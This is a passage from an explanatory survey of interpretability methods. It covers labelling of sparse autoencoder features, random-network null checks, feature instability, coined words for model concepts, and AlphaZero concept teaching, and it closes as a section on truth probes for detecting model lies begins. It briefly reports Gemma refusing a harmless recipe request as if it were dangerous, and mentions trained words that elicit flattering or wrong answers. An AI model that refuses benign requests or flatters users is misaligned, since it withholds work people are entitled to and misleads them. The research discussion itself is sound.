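A verbalizer can also label a sparse autoencoder's features without reading any example texts. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave feature directions to an NLA's verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, though they call the trial "super unscientific". They also tried to score existing labels by giving them to the reconstructor and comparing its output with the feature's direction, but the scores were almost always very bad. This is not surprising, because the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, and a feature is only one component of an activation.

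Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to write labels from feature directions. On features outside the training data, agreement with existing labels ranged from about 4% for the smallest model to 80.5% for the largest on its easiest test. On a broader sample of features, the largest model reached 56%. Meng and colleagues tested only features whose existing labels had passed a quality filter, so agreement across all features could be lower.

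Agreement with the existing labels also doesn't show that a description is accurate. Those labels came from the texts that activated each feature most strongly, so a verbalizer that imitated them perfectly would leave out the weaker activations too. But since the verbalizer received only the direction, the agreement does show that a direction alone can carry much of the information in its label.

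## What the analysis tools add and what they miss

An explainer or verbalizer will label almost any direction it receives, even one from a network that has learned nothing. To find out how much a good label reveals about a model, researchers have to run the same tools on cases where there is nothing to find and compare the results.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made random versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. A third used the model's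 weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

They trained SAEs on each version, sampled 100 features from every SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. On fuzzing, the results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones. This gap fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that labels scored better on a trained one-layer model than on a random one.

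Some labels for features in random networks sound quite abstract. The strongest examples for one feature all contained "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the explainer's label was about individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. The feature did fire consistently, but the explainer supplied the abstract concept.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the words and ideas it could contain, and a random network preserves this. Let **z** be a list of concept strengths, nearly all of them zero, and let the columns of **D** be the concepts' directions. The input is then **Dz** plus some noise **ε**, and multiplying it by random weights **W** gives

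$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but **z** has not, so an SAE may still recover it. The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. When the researchers passed unstructured random numbers through a small random network, an SAE could compress the output almost as well as when the input was sparse. They found some evidence for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in language models.

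One simple measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated, in bits, how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "papers" scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3. This number rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. Random networks therefore seem to yield mostly single-token detectors. These are easy to label, so an average label score hides the difference. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

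A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling pipeline. That seems plausible, because a feature that fires on one word can pass a test against random text especially easily. Better tests might separate the two kinds of network, but the result still applies to the many published labels supported only by these scores.

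### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the experiment: it uses a trained language model but keeps part of the SAE random. The table gives results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Concept detection" is how accurately a single feature identifies things like sentiment or a text's language, where chance is 0.50. "Causal editing" measures how well swapping features changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

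| SAE | FVE | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions completely random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights completely random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-random directions also led to label scores almost as high as full training did, but training could still change these directions substantially. The researchers let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn when each feature should fire. When the researchers fixed the encoder's weights instead, only about 30% of features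 had label scores above 0.7.

The study shows that SAEs can score well without well-placed directions, but it doesn't show that the SAEs learned nothing. Fully trained SAEs kept a statistically significant lead in all 30 comparisons of fraction of variance explained (FVE), 21 of 30 for concept detection, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of SAE all reached an FVE of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

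A much cruder method can also score well on reconstruction. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes sorting activations into clusters and replacing each activation with its cluster's average. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. StefanHex considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, but it does mean that explaining much of the variance isn't enough to show that activations are sums of separate features.

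### Splitting and absorption

Even if features reflect something learned, a single feature may not be a unit that the model uses. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of one broad feature. San Francisco, for example, had one feature in a smaller dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and eleven in a larger one. We therefore can't use the number of features for a concept to count how many separate ideas of it the model has.

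In feature absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L stays off on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature fires instead. Someone checking the general feature's label would record "lion" as an exception and might conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter.

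The sparsity penalty can cause this even when the model has no such exception. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to its activation for any word that starts with L and (0, 1) for anything about lions, so "lion" gives (1, 1). Two features with those directions would each fire at 1, for a total strength of 2. If the "lion" feature instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. The information about the letter L is still in the activation, but the SAE has moved it into a feature labelled "lion".

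How often absorption happens probably depends on the part of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found none in their SAEs for MLP layers, although they caution that the usual test was designed mainly for the residual stream. Where absorption does occur, a longer label would be the wrong fix. "Words that start with L, except lion" would better predict when the feature fires, but it would describe the SAE more accurately than it describes the model.

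### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If features were units of the model, SAEs that differ only in their seed should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of such SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, making the pairs as similar as possible each time. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of eight others.

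Features that did recur had very similar labels. Both Pythia SAEs had one for adverbs of frequency such as "often", and both labels scored above 0.9. But one SAE also had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.87. The closest available match in the other SAE was for characters embedded in longer words. A researcher with only that other SAE would not know that the citation feature was possible, so the absence of a feature for some concept is poor evidence that the model lacks that concept.

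Agreement is higher in some settings. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. The dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and the paper compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose had also found more agreement in smaller dictionaries and in older types of SAE, so no single rate of agreement applies to all SAEs.

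Most of the GPT-2 features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often, and their labels were more often about spelling, with 38.9% containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. Deleting them also harmed the model's predictions less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to compensate for their rarity. But the directions of the unstable features in one SAE lay largely in the same subspace as those in another, which suggests that these features are not just noise.

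This can happen because many sets of directions can describe the same space. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Each SAE's three features are directions at right angles that together span the whole space. But no direction from one SAE has a similarity above 0.67 with any from the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no features in common. In such cases, SAEs reproducibly find the same space but not the same individual features. Some of these cases may occur because SAEs dilute curves across many features.

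### The part with no label

Any part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct belongs to no feature, so it has no label. The fully trained SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained 85–89% of the variance, leaving 11–15% unlabelled. To test whether the missing part matters, researchers can replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

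*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the damage is larger than papers make it look. With a good SAE inserted in one layer, a model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best result Bushnaq knew of was one tenth, for an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. These figures are rough extrapolations from how loss falls as training grows, and newer SAEs may do better, since the GPT-4 one dates from 2024. Inserting SAEs in several layers at once could increase the damage.

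Papers often report a figure called loss recovered, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A commenter on Bushnaq's post gives an example in which the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 13 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 10/11, or 91%, of the loss, even though the rise from 2 to 3 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 63%. Another commenter replies that SAEs can still be useful despite such drops. They may be useful for finding a particular concept, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the labels cover everything the model used.

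A perfect reconstruction would not guarantee the right units either. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read "size", which also applies to houses. Either the animals or the attributes fully describe the activation, but adding both together would count everything twice. If the SAE learns the animals, a simple rule about furry things becomes a long list of species, and if it learns the attributes, a simple fact about elephants becomes a mixture of fifty properties.

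One commenter objects that the attributes are the true units and an elephant is just a common combination of them. Bushnaq replies that the combination still matters if some part of the model responds to exactly that direction. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a model's use of a concept could be simple even though the available features make it look complicated.

### Interference between features

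Interference between features is one possible source of weak firings that don't fit a label. Researchers usually measure it by the angle between two directions, but Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only if both features fire. They define the interference between features *i* and *j* as

$$I_{ij} = (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

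where *π* is the share of tokens on which both fire and *M* is the average product of their strengths when they do. Separate "January" and "December" features might have a similarity of 0.87, but if they never fire on the same token, their interference is zero. Two features with a similarity of only 0.1 that fire together on 5% of tokens, with an average product of 4, have an interference of 0.02. A positive value means that the two contributions reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they partly cancel.

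The SAE's design affects how much its feature directions overlap. If the encoder has to use the same directions as the decoder and has no offsets, training pushes features that fire together towards right angles. Without those restrictions, they can keep overlapping. Costa and Tolooshams confirmed this pattern in SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. So the angle between two features is uncertain evidence about how the model itself relates the two concepts.

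Interference also occurs in a model's weights, where it can create connections that only appear to have a function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic, expands a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It persists because all the connections have to share a space of 256 dimensions, and other connections usually outweigh it.

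A person who labelled "IN" by its largest output weight would therefore report a function it doesn't have. Ranking the connections by their estimated effect on the model's predictions put "E" second and moved "utions" far down the list. But the strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text did favour Chinese characters and punctuation, so large weights aren't always misleading.

Much of the apparent complexity in this model could be removed with little effect, since deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01. But the connections that helped its predictions still outnumbered the model's original parameters. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would reduce that number, so it doesn't measure how complicated the model has to be.

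### One neuron, several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one clear concept, but in a different dataset, the top sentences for the same neuron seemed to share a different one. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

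Suppose a neuron fires on both dates and the names of ships. In a collection of contracts, its strongest examples would all be dates, while in a collection of naval histories, many would be ship names. A label based on either collection would fit those texts and pass a test on more text from the same collection. Sampling weaker firings wouldn't help much if the contracts never mention a ship. Repeating the labelling on a second dataset could reveal the mistake, and in this case a fuller description, "dates and names of ships", would correct it.

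### What each comparison can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which a simple probe could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests removes some false findings of this kind. Others are too strong to be due to chance but no stronger than those from a random network, so the paper recommends comparing results with several null models.

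The table lists these and the other comparisons above. In each case, the finding has to be clearly weaker or absent in the comparison.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The text and the network's architecture produce the finding without training |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | The finding was already present in the input embeddings |
| New random weights in one block of layers | The finding doesn't depend on what that block learned |
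| Fresh noise for every token | The labelling and scoring tools give high scores to anything |
| Randomly rotated activations | Any other set of axes would work as well as the neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The probe could fit any labels equally well |
| Partly trained model | The finding appears before the model has learned the task |
| Partly random SAE | Arbitrary directions or encoder weights would score as well |

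Most of these checks take little compute, since rotating activations or shuffling labels requires no new training. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21.

Another kind of null tests one feature at a time. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each of 512 features in Pythia 70M an artificial double called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the task, which was telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A feature passes if a classifier relies on it much more than on its knockoff. 129 features passed, of which at most 10% are expected to be false discoveries.

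Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature that perfectly detected the word "Wednesday" should fail a test for sentiment. Failing means only that the test found no good evidence linking the feature to this task. Even a feature that passes has only been shown to carry information about sentiment, which the model may or may not use.

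Beating a null model is also a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. The two sets of three directions above could both do far better than a random baseline, even though they have no feature in common.

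## Concepts for which people have no word

If a pattern passes all these comparisons but is still hard to describe, the model may have learned a concept that people have never named. In the weakest version of this claim, the concept has no single word but has a short description, like "position on a 5 × 5 grid". Similarly, a mathematician can describe the circles on which Llama adds numbers by giving their periods. In a stronger version, the concept is too intricate for a short phrase, but people can still learn it from a long explanation or from examples. In the strongest version, people cannot learn it however long they study.

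### A model's own "sentiment"

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers need new words to understand AI systems. They describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Researchers often look for concepts with familiar names, such as truth or safety, and so search only the overlap. Even there, Hewitt et al. expect the human and machine versions of a concept to differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt et al. would call its concept "sentimentₘ", with an *m* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment.

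The paper assumes this difference without testing it. An imperfect match with human ratings could mean that the network has a slightly different concept, or that it has the ordinary one and this neuron represents only part of it. The new name doesn't help decide between these explanations. It also doesn't make the neuron more predictable, because someone who reads "sentimentₘ" knows there will be exceptions but can't tell what they will be.

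A coined word becomes useful once people have learned to use it. English has no equivalent of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, so English speakers have to explain it each time. Words can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which isn't possible with a paragraph of explanation. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language might be able to describe any concept, though the description would be "potentially long and cumbersome". If so, our existing vocabulary is only inconvenient for understanding AI, a weaker claim than the one in their title.

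### Coining words for a model

To try out the idea, they added a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and trained only its embedding **e**. The rest of the model stayed fixed. Training searches for

$$\min_{\mathbf{e}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

where *x* is a prompt that contains the new word, *y*꜀ is an answer of the wanted kind and *y*ᵣ is one of the unwanted kind. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write *y*꜀ and less likely to write *y*ᵣ.

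One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The unmodified model never met these limits on the test questions, but the model with the new word often did. Another new word was for requesting an answer unlike the previous ones. Without it, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right one even in 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within 10. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

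English already has words for length and variety, so these two experiments show only that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. In a third, the researchers tried to learn something from the model. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and trained a word for "good" on the best and worst. Gemma wrote in rich, effusive language when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused, as if the recipe might be dangerous, when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. Gemma's own scores differed only slightly, averaging 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5. People learned from this word that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly and may favour effusive answers, both of which ordinary English can express.

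### Asking the model to define the word

In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a model what its new words meant. They trained seven words for Gemma 3 4B, each on examples of one kind of answer, then prompted it for synonyms and longer descriptions. Gemma had never seen a definition of any of these words. Since it could easily have made something up, as verbalizers often do, the researchers put each synonym or description into the prompt in place of the coined word and measured its effect. The score is

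$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

where *x* is some property of the answers, such as their average length, *x*_base is its usual value and *x*_train is its value in the training examples. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, for instance, and the examples for a "one-sentence" word averaged 1.2. One of the synonyms that Gemma gave for this word was "lack". The request "Give me a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, which is 65% of the way.

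| Kind of answer | Coined word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single words did badly, but descriptions of a few sentences did nearly as well as the coined words. Without the row for answers full of "like", the descriptions average 92% and the coined words 90%. The English instruction "use the word 'like' a lot" describes that concept completely, so the descriptions' 32% on that row reflects a poor description and not a limit of the language.

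Hewitt and colleagues call words such as "lack" machine-only synonyms because they seem unrelated to human readers but have a similar effect on models. "Lack" also shortened the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Showing that the synonym is machine-only would require a test with people, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also keep it brief. Some of the other synonyms may come from the embeddings' starting values. The embeddings for four of the trained words, including those for "flattering" and "full of 'like'", started as copies of the embedding for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for those two included "unique", "solitary" and "lone". The embedding for the short-answer word started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the word's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

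All seven concepts came from people, so this experiment could not have found one that people can't describe. Another coined word comes closer to naming such a concept. It is used for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the coined word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. The concept is easy to define in English, but the definition probably wouldn't help a person to recognise such answers.

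### Looking for new ideas in a chess engine

AlphaZero is a better place to look for concepts without names, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people don't have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

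AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took its preferred line of play and several worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction **v**, preferably with few non-zero entries, along which the activations for the preferred line scored higher than those for the worse lines at every step. This direction might correspond to a reason for the plan, such as making the pieces more active. If the purpose of a plan is to avoid something, the preferred line should score lower instead.

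This produced many directions, including some that represented familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To find those worth teaching, Schut and colleagues collected other positions that fitted each direction and showed some of them to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They kept a direction only if the earlier version at first chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of that direction's positions, and then improved on positions it had not yet seen. This step eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

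A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions, **u**ᵢ, in each set of activations. The novelty score compares how well *k* directions from each set can reconstruct **v**:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

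A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the direction better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this held for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The score measures only what grandmasters play, so an idea that they all understand but consider bad would also look new.

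### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

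| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before study and 24 of 51 after. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error seems too small, because results this uneven imply an error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. A gain of 0.85 could still be hard to attribute to chance, but a cruder test that considers only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence. If study made no difference, at least eight of the ten changes would go the same way about 11% of the time.

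The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other strong AlphaZero moves. The AI students did have such a comparison, and they learned less from randomly chosen positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time. Each grandmaster was taught different concepts, so no concept was taught to more than one person. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right, because it makes it plausible that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples but can't show which ones they learned.

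One of the concepts shows why examples might work better than labels. In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen later. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but that description would hardly help anyone find either move. The grandmaster scored 0 of 4 on this concept before seeing the solutions and 2 of 4 afterward.

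Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. They may share an idea that is hard to put into words, or the direction may combine several ideas. A strong player can describe each plan move by move, so only the common element lacks a name.

### Alien concepts

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves the term "alien concept" for concepts that a machine can understand but a person can't, and that are also "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. A concept that people could grasp with effort or a good explanation doesn't qualify. By this definition, any AlphaZero concepts that the grandmasters learned were not alien, even though they were new to them.

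Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no concepts that are vital to their behaviour but that people couldn't understand. The strong version, which they call explanatory optimism, is that people could understand everything important about such a system, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". They offer no argument that either version is true, and they leave it to others to define the kinds of intelligence the principle covers. They do argue that interpretability needs the weak version to be true, because researchers can't explain models whose concepts are mostly beyond them. This gives researchers a reason to hope for the weak version, but it isn't evidence.

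Evidence that a concept is alien is hard to get, because failing to teach it to people proves very little, although succeeding proves that it isn't alien. Players' results got worse on two AlphaZero concepts, but they might have improved with more than four examples or a better teacher. The chess study also can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates.

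Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest adversarial examples as something people will never be able to reason about. In these inputs, a seemingly meaningless change, such as swapping one word, drastically alters the model's answer. But at least one such change, the "@@" that disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking, can be explained in ordinary terms by how the model finds the previous line break.

Researchers also use "alien" in weaker senses. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a language-model-style network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but usually only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. But the network may have already used the human concepts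 by then and kept only what it needs to choose a move. Failing to detect "control of the centre" also doesn't establish what the deeper layers represent instead, which could be something that has an ordinary name.

### Whether models converge on shared concepts

Language models are more closely connected to human concepts than AlphaZero is, because they learn to predict text that people wrote, and this requires many of the distinctions that the writers made. If many human ideas are present even in AlphaZero, which learned chess without human examples, we should expect at least as much overlap in a language model. This is a good reason to think that most of a language model's important concepts have words, but some may not, because distinctions that no writer had in mind may also help to predict text.

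The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024, holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if they have different architectures and one learns from images and the other from text. On this view, they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no agreement on what the models are converging to.

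*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that part of the trend came from how researchers measured it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that similarity scores can rise with a model's size, or because researchers combine comparisons across many layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours.

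Two models can give every text the same nearest neighbour but differ a lot in the distances between texts, as when one model places three texts at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and the other places them at 0, 1 and 3. If models converge in this way, they would group things similarly, which would help people name the groups, but the exact spacing could still vary from model to model. This isn't settled, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best match across layers.

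*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. Trained models scored 0.612, but networks with random weights scored 0.864, so a score of 0.6 is poor evidence of shared concepts. The trained models were also most similar in how they processed their input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

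The similarities between models may also be fairly shallow. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics clustered together in three of four models, but synonyms that look different did so reliably in only one. This suggests that the similarities arise mainly because the models learned from texts in which the same words occur together. Because these patterns come from human writing, people may already have words for them. But similarity between models can't show this, since two chess engines could share a concept that no player has ever had.

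A better test would compare models with people directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies that do this using recordings of brain activity, and argues that if the hypothesis is right, larger and more capable models should match the brain more closely. Even a close match would not show that people can describe what they share with the model, because people can't put everything their brains represent into words.

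### Whether one feature has a meaning of its own

All these arguments treat concepts as separate items that people either have or lack. Grindrod (2026) questions this in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Holism is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Atomism is the opposite view, that each word has its meaning independently. A list of SAE features with one label each seems to fit atomism. It might also suggest that features are the parts that make up word meanings, so that "king" is the sum of "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

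Grindrod doubts that features are parts of meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical and we could recombine them to form different words, but no strip would mean anything. Similarly, an SAE's success at rebuilding activations from features doesn't prove that the features are parts of meaning. Labels that make sense are better evidence, but they often don't describe anything basic. In Grindrod's example from a small one-layer model, four features contribute noticeably to the word "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". One fires on forms of "grow" and contains most of the meaning, while the others concern "-ing" endings, words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body.

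This is a single example, and Grindrod chose it because so few features were active. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B also seemed too specific to be building blocks, with labels such as "references to air conditioning systems". But the sample relies on machine-written labels, and Grindrod suspects that one of the four labels for "growing" is wrong. That label mentions physical effort, but the feature's strongest examples are phrases like "her nostrils flared".

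Grindrod instead treats features like words, as points in a network where each one's meaning depends on which others are close to it. Two models would then give an item the same meaning if it has the same neighbours in both, even if their activation spaces have different axes. Gröger and colleagues still found this kind of similarity after their correction. If Grindrod is right, the remaining differences in how far apart models place items may matter little for meaning.

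Even if holism is true, a familiar label like "January" is useful because readers already know how it relates to other concepts, although the model's relations may differ, as they do on the rhyme surface. A coined word such as "sentimentₘ" is less useful because readers don't know any of its relations. The grandmasters had an advantage because they already knew many chess ideas to which they could connect a new one.

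The proposal does not fit curves well. A network needs separate points, but between any two directions in activation space there is always another. Grindrod replies that we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", so meaning must be at least partly discrete. That is plausible for unrelated topics, and Grindrod allows for exceptions such as "tall", which applies by degrees. But the curves for temperatures and weekdays have meaningful points all along them, and a network would leave most of these out.

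## A worked case: what the label "truth" covers

If a direction in a model's activations showed whether the model takes a statement to be true, investigators could use it to catch lies. Researchers have looked for such a direction for several years and have repeatedly revised what they think it represents. That makes "truth" a useful label to apply the tests to.

### The original truth direction

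Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the residual stream at the closing full stop. Their linear probe scores activations along a single direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}}$$

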